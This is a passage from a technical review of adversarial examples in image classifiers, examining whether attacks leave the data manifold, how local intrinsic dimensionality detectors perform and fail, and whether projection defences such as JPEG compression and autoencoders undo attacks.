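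The extended version, *Manifold-driven decomposition for adversarial robustness*, compares the two sides of the bound on real images. It uses an autoencoder to represent the manifold and a ResNet18 as the classifier, with L2 budgets of 1.5 on MNIST and FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing) and 0.25 on SVHN. The sum of the ordinary, normal and in-manifold risks was above the adversarial risk on FashionMNIST and SVHN, but below it on MNIST. The researchers could not compute the bound's extra term, so either that term is large on MNIST or their search missed many normal and in-manifold attacks.

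### Letters with a known manifold

In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) avoided the approximation problem by making their own dataset, FONTS. It consists of the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, each randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated. Six numbers describe the transformation, so for a given letter and font, the manifold has six dimensions in a 784-dimensional space. They attacked small convolutional networks using PGD with an L∞ budget of 0.3. For each adversarial example, they then searched for the transformation that produced the image most similar to it.

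That image was almost always the original test image, so the distance to the manifold was about equal to the length of the perturbation, and the attack had left the manifold almost at a right angle. The researchers found the same on EMNIST, an extension of MNIST, using the span of 50 nearest neighbours as the manifold.

Random noise would give nearly the same result. On FONTS, about 0.8% of its squared length would lie along the manifold, so its distance from the manifold would be 99.6% of its length. On EMNIST with 50 neighbours, that distance would be about 97% of its length. These measurements confirm that attacks leave the manifold, but they can't show that attacks do so more directly than noise.

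Stutz and colleagues have a theoretical reason to expect that. If a well-trained network's loss is constant on the manifold near an image, the gradient of the loss must be perpendicular to the manifold. But a real network's loss is only nearly constant there, and at a confidently classified image the gradient may be tiny in every direction. The argument then works only if the gradient's component along the manifold is small compared with its component perpendicular to it, which an experiment would have to establish.

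They also looked for errors on the manifold. An on-manifold adversarial example must still belong to its original class under the true distribution of images. Otherwise, an attacker could turn a 5 into a real 6 and count the network's correct answer as an error. On FONTS, the attack changed the transformation within a set limit. On the other datasets, it changed the latent code of a generative model trained on only one class, which was meant to preserve the label. Such errors existed on every dataset, though they were much harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples. They looked like plausible variations, such as a handwritten 8 without its tail or a pullover without its collar. The generative models were visibly imperfect in places, with some misshapen letters and mostly unconvincing on-manifold examples for CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces.

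In their most informative experiment, Stutz and colleagues varied the number of training images from 250 to 40,000. The success rate of on-manifold attacks fell as test error fell. They conclude that on-manifold errors are simply generalisation errors, which a large enough test set would reveal. On FONTS, the success rate of ordinary attacks hardly changed unless the network had adversarial training. The link between test error and on-manifold success was weaker on Fashion-MNIST, where the generative model approximated the data manifold less closely.

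This result is better evidence for the off-manifold argument than the distances are. It fits the premise that training images determine a network's behaviour only in the directions in which they vary. If so, adding training images should reduce errors on the manifold but have little effect on errors off it. Training with on-manifold adversarial examples also improved accuracy on unaltered images, especially when there were few training images. Ordinary adversarial training, by contrast, needed about 1.5 to 2 times as much data on FONTS to reach the same accuracy as normal training.

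### Errors on a sphere

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Spheres*, found errors on a manifold defined by a simple formula. Their data are points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the task is to tell which sphere a point is on. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 ReLU units on 50 million points, then tested it on 20 million more without finding an error. They then attacked it with a version of PGD that returned the point to its own sphere after every step. The attack found errors on the inner sphere at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting points. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

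Errors can be this rare and this close because nearly all the area of a high-dimensional sphere lies near its equator. Each coordinate of a random point on the unit sphere in n dimensions has a typical size of only 1/√n, or about 0.045 when n is 500. Suppose a classifier errs on 1% of the sphere. Its errors are farthest from the other points, on average, when they form a single cap around a pole. But even that cap begins only about 0.10 above the equator, so most points are close to an error.

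Gilmer and colleagues proved a general limit on this basis. If μ is the share of the sphere that a model gets wrong, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n,

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The limit holds for any model. At an error rate of one in 10 million it is still only about 0.23. The distances they measured on three architectures were close to the limit.

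A simpler network shows how errors can arise without noticeably lowering accuracy. It squares its hidden values, so its decision boundary is an ellipsoid, and it classifies every point correctly if the coefficient for each of the ellipsoid's 500 axes is between 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, the network made no errors in a random sample of 20 million, yet most of the coefficients were outside this range. A typical point has a small component along every axis, so the errors in the coefficients average out. An attacker can prevent this by moving the point towards a few badly fitted axes. Even when the researchers started training from a perfect ellipsoid, adversarial examples appeared within 1,000 steps, because lowering the average loss increased the worst-case loss.

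The spheres example refutes the claim that adversarial examples must lie off the manifold, but it is weak evidence about manifolds with far fewer dimensions than the space around them. Each sphere has 499 dimensions in a space of 500. When Gilmer and colleagues trained the same network on spheres in fewer than 100 dimensions, their attack found no errors. This mechanism may be weak for photographs if they vary in only a few dozen ways, but it could matter much more if they vary in hundreds.

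They also found that ordinary test error does not force MNIST networks to be vulnerable. Cutting off one end of a high-variance PCA direction gave a set of errors that contained 1% of the images but was 6.59 away from an image on average. A real convolutional network had a lower error rate, 0.7%, but its nearest error was only 1.3 away on average. A cut across a low-variance direction, which produces the kind of errors that boundary tilting does, gave a set that contained just 0.01% of the images but was only 0.084 away on average.

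Other methods do classify the spheres robustly. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) uses the pattern of distances between data points, which small changes barely affect, and obtains an almost perfect robust classifier from a modest amount of data. This is compatible with the theorem, because the classifier makes hardly any errors. Nearest neighbours, which resisted the attacks in Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's experiments, fail on the spheres because a random point on the outer sphere is typically closer to a point on the inner sphere (about 1.64 away) than to another point on the outer sphere (about 1.84 away).

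### Attacks through generative models

In *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness*, Lin, Lau and colleagues (2020) trained StyleGAN, a generative model, on ImageNet photographs from ten broad classes, then replaced each photograph with the most similar image that StyleGAN could generate. Every image in the resulting dataset, On-Manifold ImageNet, lies exactly on a known manifold, although it is StyleGAN's manifold rather than that of the original photographs.

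*Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2022) kept the original MNIST and CIFAR-10 images and used generative models that take the class as an input. The table below gives accuracy under ordinary PGD, which changes pixels, and under PGD that changes the latent code.

| Data | Training | No attack | Pixel attack | Latent attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
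| MNIST | Ordinary | 98.82% | 3.92% | 10.74% |
| MNIST | On pixel attacks | 98.73% | 95.51% | 15.53% |
| MNIST | On latent attacks | 98.63% | 2.11% | 96.78% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 91.80% | 5.39% | 3.41% |
| CIFAR-10 | On pixel attacks | 80.72% | 50.18% | 8.51% |
| CIFAR-10 | On latent attacks | 78.93% | 3.21% | 26.66% |
| On-Manifold ImageNet | Ordinary | 74.72% | 0.00% | 0.26% |
| On-Manifold ImageNet | On pixel attacks | 73.31% | 38.88% | 7.23% |
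| On-Manifold ImageNet | On latent attacks | 78.10% | 0.25% | 27.53% |

Xiao and colleagues conclude that on-manifold attacks succeed more often than off-manifold ones. For networks with ordinary training, this is true only on CIFAR-10, and by a small margin. For networks trained on pixel attacks, it is true on every dataset, but those networks had learned to resist pixel attacks, and their training included no on-manifold attacks. The On-Manifold ImageNet figures come from Lin and colleagues, and Xiao and colleagues list nearly the same numbers under "ImageNet", so the two papers are not independent evidence on this dataset.

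The limits on the size of the changes are not comparable either. On CIFAR-10, training allowed changes of up to 8/255 to each pixel value or 0.1 to the latent code, and Xiao and colleagues note that the images from latent attacks are not close to the originals. A higher success rate for the latent attack may just reflect a larger allowed change.

The table shows more convincingly that resistance to one kind of attack gives little protection against the other, so the two kinds exploit largely different weaknesses. A network can learn some resistance to both, as the CIFAR-10 network trained on both kinds reached 49.77% accuracy under pixel attacks and 28.54% under latent attacks. Training on latent attacks also raised clean accuracy on On-Manifold ImageNet, in line with what Stutz and colleagues found on smaller images.

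*NatADiff* (2025) describes a way to generate natural-looking adversarial images by steering a diffusion model towards the border between two classes. In two-dimensional maps of a classifier's features, the resulting images formed clusters between the true class and the target class. Such maps distort distances and show the classifier's features rather than pixels, so they do not measure how far the images are from the data manifold.

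### Attacks along the main directions

Xiao and colleagues used PCA to make a fairer comparison. They ran PGD with the same L2 budget in two subspaces of equal size, one spanned by the directions in which images of a class vary most and the other by those in which they vary least. With 500 directions each, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy fell to 12% when the attack used the top directions and 22% when it used the bottom ones, compared with 5.27% under an unrestricted attack. The network was therefore somewhat more vulnerable to changes along high-variance directions than along low-variance ones.

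Their result for an adversarially trained network is unclear because the paper is inconsistent. With 1,000 directions, accuracy was 58.74% in one subspace and 66.43% in the other. The paper's text gives the lower accuracy for the bottom directions, which would mean attacks there succeed more often, but according to its heading and conclusion, attacks in the top directions do.

The paper's theory supports part of the off-manifold view. It assumes that each class follows a normal distribution and measures the loss by how improbable an image is. If the data have no variance in some direction, any step in that direction produces an impossible image and makes the loss infinite, so an unrestricted attack concentrates there. On-manifold attacks also raise the loss, but less than off-manifold ones, so they have little influence on adversarial training. This could explain why adversarially trained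 networks resist latent attacks so poorly. However, a classifier does not necessarily get an improbable image wrong.

### Classes that overlap on the manifold

In their paper about on-manifold inseparability, Haldar and colleagues call high-variance directions "on-manifold" and low-variance directions "off-manifold", so they don't need an exact surface. Their hummingbird example relied on slow learning in the low-variance directions. Learning is slow there because gradient descent uses a single step size. The loss curves most sharply in the high-variance directions, so the step must be small enough for those, which makes it too small for fast progress in the others. This matters when the classes overlap in the high-variance directions, because the overlap soon limits how far learning in those directions can reduce the loss, and only learning in the low-variance directions can reduce it further.

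They prove the difference in speed for logistic regression and for two-layer linear networks, on data that fill two overlapping boxes. If the boxes do not overlap in the high-variance directions, those directions are enough to separate the classes, and training finds a robust boundary quickly. The argument therefore needs overlap, which is not guaranteed. If two boxes share half their width in each of ten directions, only 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%, of each box's volume is in the other. Real classes need not be box-shaped, so this calculation does not show how much they overlap.

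If slow learning is the cause, a better optimiser should help. Haldar and colleagues used one that estimates the curvature of the loss and takes longer steps in flat directions. After 1,000 passes of ordinary training, a convolutional network kept about 80% accuracy on MNIST under PGD at an L∞ budget of 0.3, and about 40% on Fashion-MNIST. Mądry and colleagues had reported 3.5% on MNIST at the same budget after ordinary training. As with the long CIFAR-10 runs, gradient masking could explain these results.

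On this account, adversarial training works because perturbing the training images in every direction adds variance to the directions that had little, which speeds up learning in those directions.

### How far the results conflict

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from different definitions of the manifold. The last column of the next table gives k/n, the share of random noise that lies along the manifold, which is the baseline for judging whether an attack points off it.

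| Study and data | What counts as the manifold | k | n | On-manifold share of noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stutz and colleagues, FONTS | Transformations of one letter | 6 | 784 | 0.8% |
| Stutz and colleagues, EMNIST | Span of 50 nearest neighbours | 50 | 784 | 6.4% |
| Shamir and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Surface of an autoencoder | 128 | 3,072 | 4.2% |
| Li and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Top PCA directions of the dataset | 300 | 3,072 | 9.8% |
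| Xiao and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Top PCA directions of each class | 500 | 3,072 | 16.3% |
| Gilmer and colleagues, spheres | The sphere | 499 | 500 | 99.8% |

In these studies, networks make errors both on and off the manifold. Gilmer and colleagues and Stutz and colleagues both found on-manifold errors and link them to ordinary test error, although their work is sometimes presented as conflicting.

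The results of Li and colleagues and of Xiao and colleagues are harder to reconcile. Li and colleagues found that the gradient of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network had only about 4% to 6% of its squared length in the top 300 directions, less than noise would have. That suggests the top directions are less vulnerable than average, whereas Xiao and colleagues found them more vulnerable than the bottom ones. But Xiao and colleagues compared only the top 500 directions with the bottom 500, leaving out the 2,072 in between. Both results could be correct if the gradient lies mostly in that middle range, where images vary a little but not negligibly. These directions could hold the fine detail that networks learn late in training, and whether they count as on the manifold depends on the cutoff a researcher chooses.

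Haldar and colleagues would call many of them off-manifold, though they may carry real information about the label, like the hummingbird's beak. On FONTS, by contrast, no real letter varies in an off-manifold direction. Evidence that networks rely on off-manifold directions in Haldar and colleagues' sense therefore does not show that the networks respond to meaningless directions.

Salvatore and colleagues use "manifold" in another sense, to mean the set of inputs that a network confidently assigns to one class. For the class "truck" and a range of networks, they measured how far this set was from random noise and from natural images of other classes. The two distances rose and fell together across the networks, and the natural images were only slightly closer than the noise.

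## Local intrinsic dimensionality as a mark of adversarial regions

Testing whether attacks leave the data manifold requires a model of the manifold, whereas estimating local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) requires only the distances from a point to its neighbours. Ma and colleagues proposed using LID to recognise adversarial regions. They expected these regions to lie just off the manifold and extend in many dimensions.

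Ma and colleagues start with an image on a surface of few dimensions. Its close neighbours are on the same surface, so they lie in only a few directions from it. An attack can change every pixel, so it can push the image off the surface in any of the remaining directions. They argue that the altered image would probably not fool the network if all its neighbours still belonged to its original class. The neighbours of an altered image that does fool it should therefore come from several surfaces, which together span more directions than any one surface.

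The last step is doubtful in pixel space. An adversarial change there is usually much smaller than the distance to the nearest other image, so the altered image keeps nearly the same neighbours. The step is more plausible in a network's later layers, where the altered image can end up among images of another class.

Most of the experiments test only whether LID is typically higher at adversarial examples than at natural images. Even if it is, high LID need not cause a network's errors or identify them reliably.

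### The definition and a worked example

Let F(r) be the probability that a randomly drawn image lies within a distance r of the image x. The LID of x is the value that

r · F′(r) / F(r)

approaches as r goes to 0. On an evenly filled surface of m dimensions, F(r) grows as r to the power m, and the formula gives exactly m. Real data are less regular, so LID is rarely a whole number. It describes a single point, unlike the dimension of a whole hidden layer, which Jiang, Zhou and Huang studied.

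In practice, researchers estimate LID from the distances r₁ to r_k between x and its k nearest neighbours (here k counts neighbours, not dimensions):

LID ≈ −1 / [ average of log(rᵢ / r_k) ].

Suppose the four nearest neighbours are at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4. The ratios to the largest distance are 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, their natural logarithms average −0.59, and the estimate is about 1.7. For distances of 3.4, 3.7, 3.9 and 4, the logarithms average −0.066 and the estimate is about 15. The estimate is high when the neighbours are at nearly the same distance, as they tend to be in a space of many dimensions. It depends only on the ratios, so doubling every distance does not change it.

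The estimate can also rise without any neighbours in new directions. Put the four neighbours at 1, 2, 3 and 4 along a straight line, and lift x off the line by 5 at a right angle. By Pythagoras's theorem the distances become 5.1, 5.4, 5.8 and 6.4, and the estimate rises from 1.7 to 8.1, although the neighbours still lie on one line. For a point at height h above a flat, evenly filled surface of m dimensions, the formula gives

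m / (1 − h²/r²)

at any distance r greater than h. If the neighbours are 20 times as far away as the point is high, this exceeds m by only 0.25%. If the height is 90% of the distance to the neighbours, it is more than five times m. Small changes to pixels should therefore barely affect LID in pixel space, but they could affect it a great deal in a layer where the network has magnified them.

If all natural images lay exactly on the surface, F(r) would be zero at every distance below h, and the limit that defines LID would not exist for a point off the surface. The experiments therefore use an estimate at a moderate distance instead.

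### Detectors based on density and on dimension

Before LID, Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) described a detector in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*. They assumed that adversarial examples lie off the manifold, and therefore far from most training images of the class the network wrongly chooses. To measure this, they compared an image's activations in the last hidden layer with those of each training image in the predicted class. Each comparison adds exp(−d²/σ²) to a total, where d is the distance between the two sets of activations and σ sets how quickly the contribution falls as d grows. The total is called the kernel density, and a low value suggests an attack.

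Kernel density can miss an adversarial example that ends up close to the wrong class, so Feinman and colleagues added a measure of uncertainty. They ran the network 50 times on each image with randomly chosen units switched off and recorded how much its output varied. The combined detector had an AUC of 92.6% on MNIST, 85.5% on CIFAR-10 and 90.2% on SVHN. The AUC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen adversarial example a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless image, so guessing gives 50%. The harmless images included some with random noise of about the same size as the attacks, so that a detector could not score well just by recognising any disturbance.

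Ma and colleagues argued that local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) can distinguish adversarial points from normal ones in cases where density cannot. In an artificial example, a normal and an adversarial point had the same kernel density and the same average distance to their 50 neighbours, but the LID estimate was 1.53 for the normal point and 4.36 for the adversarial one.

They tested the idea on convolutional networks with 5 layers for MNIST, 12 for CIFAR-10 and 6 for SVHN. Searching a whole dataset for neighbours takes a lot of computation, so they drew batches of 100 normal images and used the 20 or 30 nearest neighbours in each batch. They estimated LID at every stage of the network, including pooling and the final softmax, and trained a logistic regression on these estimates to separate adversarial examples from normal and noisy images.

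Their attacks were FGSM, two versions of its iterative form (BIM), an attack that changes a few pixels strongly (JSMA) and the Carlini-Wagner attack. One version of BIM stops as soon as the network misclassifies the image, and the other always takes 50 steps, which usually carry the image well past the decision boundary. The table gives the AUC for kernel density and for LID.

| Attack | MNIST, density | MNIST, LID | CIFAR-10, density | CIFAR-10, LID | SVHN, density | SVHN, LID |
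|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 78.1% | 96.9% | 64.9% | 82.4% | 70.4% | 97.6% |
| BIM, stopped at first error | 98.1% | 99.6% | 68.4% | 82.5% | 77.2% | 87.6% |
| BIM, 50 steps | 98.6% | 99.8% | 98.7% | 99.8% | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| JSMA | 68.8% | 92.2% | 85.8% | 95.9% | 86.5% | 95.1% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 95.2% | 99.2% | 91.4% | 98.9% | 87.4% | 97.6% |

LID did better in all fifteen comparisons and also beat density and uncertainty combined. A CIFAR-10 detector trained only on FGSM examples still had an AUC of 82% to 93% on the other attacks, which suggests that the adversarial regions of different attacks have something in common.

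For the Carlini-Wagner attack on CIFAR-10, LID began to separate adversarial from harmless images only in the fully connected layers, and separated them most clearly at the softmax output. This fits the expectation that tiny pixel changes have little effect on LID until the network magnifies them.

At the softmax output, however, high LID may simply mean that an image is near a decision boundary. A batch of 100 images from ten classes has about ten images per class. If the network classifies an image confidently, about ten of its 20 nearest neighbours belong to the same class and have almost identical outputs, while the other ten are far away, which gives an estimate below 1. An attack that stops at the boundary leaves two classes nearly tied at a probability of 0.5 each. The roughly 20 images of those two classes are all about 0.71 away, and if their distances average 2% less than the largest,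 the estimate is about 50. Closeness to the boundary can't explain why LID detected the 50-step version of BIM so well, since those images lie far beyond it. But it suggests that attacks whose images are misclassified more confidently would be harder to detect at the softmax output.

### Confident attacks and attacks from other networks

The Carlini-Wagner attack's confidence setting, κ, is the margin by which the wrong class's logit must exceed the highest other logit. Ma and colleagues had used κ = 0, so their examples lay just past the decision boundary. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, raised κ to as much as 40. They first trained a separate detector for each of five κ values, which favours the defender, and then a single detector on all five together.

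| κ | CIFAR-10, AUC | CIFAR-10, attacks detected | CIFAR-10, detected after mixed training | MNIST, attacks detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.1% | 89.2% | 44.6% | 58.6% |
| 10 | 93.9% | 65.4% | 43.1% | 53.8% |
| 20 | 83.2% | 43.2% | 42.7% | 36.8% |
| 30 | 82.9% | 43.3% | 43.7% | 31.5% |
| 40 | 82.9% | 40.4% | 41.7% | 48.9% |

Detection on CIFAR-10 fell by more than half between κ = 0 and κ = 20, and training on a mixture of confidences made detection worse at low κ without helping much at high κ. A logistic regression can draw only a single straight dividing line, which may not suit both low- and high-confidence examples. The CIFAR-10 detector also missed many low-confidence examples from EAD, a related attack that also penalises the L1 size of the change. At κ = 0 it caught only 43% or 65% of them, depending on the rule for choosing among successful changes.

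Lu and colleagues also made adversarial examples on one network and tested them on another that had an LID detector. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught between 1% and 23% of them. The 1% figure is misleading because the target network still classified 96% of those images correctly, so there were few successful attacks to catch. The MNIST results are stronger evidence because, at κ = 40, almost all the EAD examples fooled the target and its detector missed about two-thirds of them.

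On MNIST at κ = 0, the target network classified 98.9% of the transferred images correctly, but the detector flagged 25.9% of them. Nearly all the flagged images were therefore classified correctly. Flagging them might still be useful to a defender because they had been altered, but LID was not identifying errors.

Ma and colleagues replied with further tests on CIFAR-10 networks that used batch normalisation. On these networks, LID detected both the Carlini-Wagner attack and EAD with an AUC above 98%, at confidence settings of κ = 0 and κ = 40. LID's sensitivity to attack confidence thus depends on how the network was built and trained. They added that their aim was to characterise adversarial regions rather than offer a perfect detector.

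An attacker who knows about a detector can try to evade it as well as fool the classifier. Ma and colleagues tested this by adding LID to the attack's objective, and the attack failed on at least 95.7% of images. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner also had little success with attacks that tried to lower LID. But they found that the detector missed nearly all high-confidence adversarial examples, even though these were not designed to evade it. Adversarial examples therefore do not always have high LID.

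### Learned and revised measures

LID reduces the neighbours' distances to one number and ignores their classes. In *Learning to Characterize Adversarial Subspaces*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2019) instead trained a small transformer that takes each neighbour's distance, class label and rank and outputs the probability that the image is adversarial.

The improvement was largest where LID was weak. For the Carlini-Wagner attack on a CIFAR-10 ShuffleNet, a compact convolutional network, the AUC rose from 72.6% with LID to 82.9% with the transformer. On an ImageNet ResNet, however, LID did better, at 72.3% to the transformer's 63.8%. The hardest test used a different attack and a different network from those used in training. After training on BIM examples for ShuffleNet, the LID detector had an AUC of about 50% on DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner examples for ResNet, no better than guessing. The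 transformer scored 65% and 59%, respectively. If all adversarial regions shared one clear dimensional signature, both detectors should have done much better.

Mao and colleagues also attacked the detectors directly, and 16% of the adversarial examples got past the transformer, while 72% got past LID. Looking up neighbours gives no usable gradient, so the attack on the transformer used a rough substitute, moving the example towards a natural image of another class. A better attack might succeed more often.

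A later version of the method uses the neighbour distances without averaging them. Lorenz, Keuper and Keuper (2023), in *Unfolding Local Growth Rate Estimates for (Almost) Perfect Adversarial Detection*, point out that the variance of the LID estimate grows with the square of LID, so higher estimates are less reliable. With 20 neighbours, an estimate of 50 has a standard error of about 11. They also found that LID estimates have a long upper tail, which makes it hard to tell adversarial examples from natural images with high LID.

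Averaging also hides differences between neighbourhoods. Distances of 0.5, 3, 4 and 4 give the same estimate as 1, 2, 3 and 4, although one set includes a very close neighbour. Lorenz and colleagues therefore record

−log(rᵢ / r_k)

separately for every neighbour and call the resulting list multiLID. For these two sets the lists are 2.08, 0.29, 0, 0 and 1.39, 0.69, 0.29, 0. They also replaced the logistic regression with a random forest, which combines many decision trees and can draw curved boundaries between the two groups.

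In tests on a wide ResNet and VGG-16 with CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, multiLID separated clean from attacked images almost perfectly for six attacks, including PGD and AutoAttack. The values for the nearest neighbours were much higher for clean images than for FGSM examples, which means that clean images had some neighbours much closer than the rest, as we would expect if FGSM moves images away from the clean data. But each detector was trained and tested on the same attack, which is easier than recognising an unfamiliar one. The signature is not specific to attacks either, since *Detecting Images Generated by Deep Diffusion Models using their Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2023) uses multiLID to recognise synthetic images that nobody altered to fool a classifier.

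Recent work extends these measures to other models. *GeoDetect* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses LID, kernel density and two other distance-based scores to detect attacks on models that match images with text. Its theory predicts that attacked images lie farther, on average, from randomly chosen clean images in the model's internal space. This supports scores that use distance directly, but it does not imply higher LID, because LID stays the same if all distances grow in proportion. *Dimensionality-Aware Anomaly Detection in Learned Representations of Self-Supervised Speech Models* (2026) applies LID to the layers of speech models, and *Geometry-Guided Adversarial Prompt Detection via Curvature and Local Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) applies it to text prompts. The latter notes that the choice of representation and neighbourhood affects how well LID separates harmful from clean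 prompts.

In *GradID*, Razmjoo, Sharifian and Bagheri Shouraki (2025) computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights of a network's last layers, one gradient per image, and estimated the dimension of the resulting set of points. The dimension was lower for adversarial examples than for natural images. They suggest that the loss is steep around an adversarial example, which confines the gradients to fewer directions. The lower dimension is compatible with adversarial examples having higher LID in the hidden layers, because the two measurements concern different spaces.

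Razmjoo and colleagues' detector adds an image's gradient to a set of gradients from natural images and checks how much the set's estimated dimension changes. It caught 92.7% to 100% of attacks on CIFAR-10, depending on the type of attack. But it flags any image whose change falls outside the range of the middle 80% of clean images, so it should also flag about one clean image in five. It also computes the loss with the correct label, which a detector in real use would not have. They acknowledge that they focused on attacks not designed to evade the detector.

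### Whether high dimension makes an image vulnerable

Detection experiments measure LID after the attack, so they can't establish that high LID made the attack possible. It may be a result of moving the image. Weerasinghe, Alpcan and colleagues (2021), in *Local Intrinsic Dimensionality Signals Adversarial Perturbations*, derived upper and lower limits on the LID of a displaced point. Apart from a small correction, both limits equal

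log(F(y) / F(s)) / log(y / s),

where s is the distance the point moved, y is its new distance from some other data point, and F is the distribution of distances from its new position. Lengthening the move can shrink both the top and the bottom of this fraction, so the formula alone does not guarantee that LID rises. In their measurements on MNIST and CIFAR-10, it did rise with the length of the move. They tested moves up to 2.5 times the distance to a fairly close neighbour, which is much longer than a typical adversarial change. The formula makes no reference to a classifier, so it applies equally to moves that fool a network and moves that don't.

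The best-known argument that high dimension causes vulnerability concerns the natural image before any attack. In *The Vulnerability of Learning to Adversarial Perturbation Increases with Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Amsaleg, Bailey and colleagues (2016) studied nearest-neighbour classification under an attack that picks the image's k-th nearest neighbour, which belongs to another class, and moves the image straight towards that neighbour until it is the nearest one.

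In m dimensions, the nearest of 100 neighbours is typically about (1/100)^(1/m) times as far away as the hundredth. That is a tenth as far in 2 dimensions but 95% as far in 100. When all the neighbours are almost equally distant, a short step towards any one of them can make it the nearest. The theorem states that the step is long enough if it covers a share δ of the distance to the chosen neighbour, where δ is slightly more than

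1 − (2k)^(−2/LID).

For k = 100, δ is 0.41 at an LID of 20, 0.10 at 100 and 0.01 at 1,000. The proof assumes Euclidean distance, a δ below one half, an LID that varies continuously around the image, and a sample that grows without limit. "Nearest" refers to the expected number of closer points, so the theorem does not guarantee the result for a particular dataset.

Amsaleg and colleagues checked the trend on artificial data with up to a billion points and on three collections of image features. In every case, the necessary step became shorter as LID rose. Only 22 of 10,000 test points needed a longer step than the formula gives in the collection of a billion image descriptors, but many did in the much smaller ImageNet and CIFAR-10 collections.

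A later version of the theorem stated that a step of slightly more than 1 − (1/k)^(1/LID) would always succeed. Furon (2020), who co-wrote that version, showed in *An alternative proof of the vulnerability of retrieval in high intrinsic dimensionality* that such a step succeeds only with some probability. In Furon's setting, the attacker moves a stored point towards a query. By Furon's formula, a step of exactly 1 − (1/k)^(1/LID) makes the hundredth-nearest point the nearest only about 37% of the time. The necessary step still shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/LID, and the predicted distribution closely matched measurements on six large datasets.

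The theorem therefore supports a link between dimension and vulnerability for nearest-neighbour classifiers, but it explains little about the tiny changes that fool convolutional networks. At an LID of 26, the top of the range that Pope and colleagues estimated for CIFAR-10, the formula for k = 100 gives a δ of about a third, and an image blended a third of the way towards another photograph would be visibly different. Amsaleg and colleagues only conjecture that the same trend holds for deep networks. The theorem also does not predict that adversarial examples will have high LID, because the LID in the formula is that of the original image.

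A convolutional network can also become easier to fool while the images' LID in pixel space stays the same, as happened with the grey borders that Haldar and colleagues put around MNIST digits. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reports that adversarial examples become easier to construct as the ambient dimension rises, but leaves open whether the data or the networks are responsible.

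## Whether returning images to the manifold removes the errors

An LID detector can only flag an image as suspicious. If attacks work by pushing images off the data manifold, moving each image back to the nearest point on the manifold before the network classifies it should undo the attack. Researchers developed this idea as a defence, but it also tests the off-manifold explanation.

If the projection is perfect and the original image x lies on the manifold, the projected image is within 2ε of x, by the argument of Zhang and colleagues. The network can then fail only if it misclassifies an image on the manifold within that distance, an error that projection cannot remove. If every adversarial example depends on leaving the manifold, a perfect projection should make every attack fail.

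In practice, projections onto the manifold are approximate, and most are neural networks that an attacker can also fool. If projecting an image doesn't correct the error, the classifier may make errors on the manifold, or the projection may have moved the image to the wrong place. If it does correct the error, then the error depended on something the projection removed, but blurring the image might have removed it just as well.

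The meaning of a result also depends on what the attacker knows. Attacking the classifier alone tests why ordinary adversarial examples work, but attacking the projection and classifier together amounts to attacking a new, larger network. Success against that network does not show that ordinary adversarial examples were on the manifold.

### JPEG compression

Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016), in *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, started from the argument that adversarial images lie off the manifold, with a "data subspace" in place of the manifold. They could not project onto that subspace, so they used a larger set that contains it, the set of possible JPEG images. Most image datasets, including ImageNet, consist of JPEG files. An adversarial change almost certainly takes an image out of that set, and compressing the image again brings it back.

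They attacked OverFeat, a convolutional network with 58% accuracy on unaltered ImageNet images, using FGSM.

| Size of the FGSM change | Accuracy before compression | Accuracy after compression |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 23% | 48% |
| 5/255 | 11% | 26% |
| 10/255 | 9% | 17% |

A control experiment tested whether any disturbance of the same size would help. It shuffled the values of the change that compression made to each attacked image, then added the shuffled change to the attacked image. For the smallest attack, this lowered accuracy to 7%, whereas compression raised it to 48%, so the direction of the correction matters as well as its size.

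This still doesn't show that the correction returned the images to the data manifold. JPEG describes each small block of an image by the strengths of its spatial frequencies and rounds them. The possible results form a grid of points in many thousands of dimensions, not a thin surface. Rounding tends to erase changes that are small compared with the grid's spacing and keep larger ones, which would produce the pattern in the table whether or not the changes pointed off the manifold.

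Compression also fails against attacks designed for it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* reports that such attacks bypassed JPEG compression and four other image transformations and reduced accuracy to 0% even for the strongest of the five.

### Autoencoders

*MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) uses autoencoders trained only on natural images. If an autoencoder's copy of an image differs too much from the original, MagNet treats the image as far from the manifold and rejects it. Otherwise, it passes the copy to the classifier. On CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy under the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack from 0% to 93.7%, counting rejected attacks as correct, and lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 90.6% to 86.8%. Using copies in place of the images worked best against low-confidence attacks, while rejection worked best against high-confidence ones, as we would expect if high-confidence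 attacks lie farther from the manifold.

However, the CIFAR-10 autoencoder was a poor model of the image manifold and closer to a learned smoothing filter. It had three layers of 3 by 3 filters and did not compress the image, so each output pixel depended only on a 7 by 7 patch of the input. Meng and Chen also defined adversarial examples as inputs that do not occur naturally, which excludes errors on the manifold.

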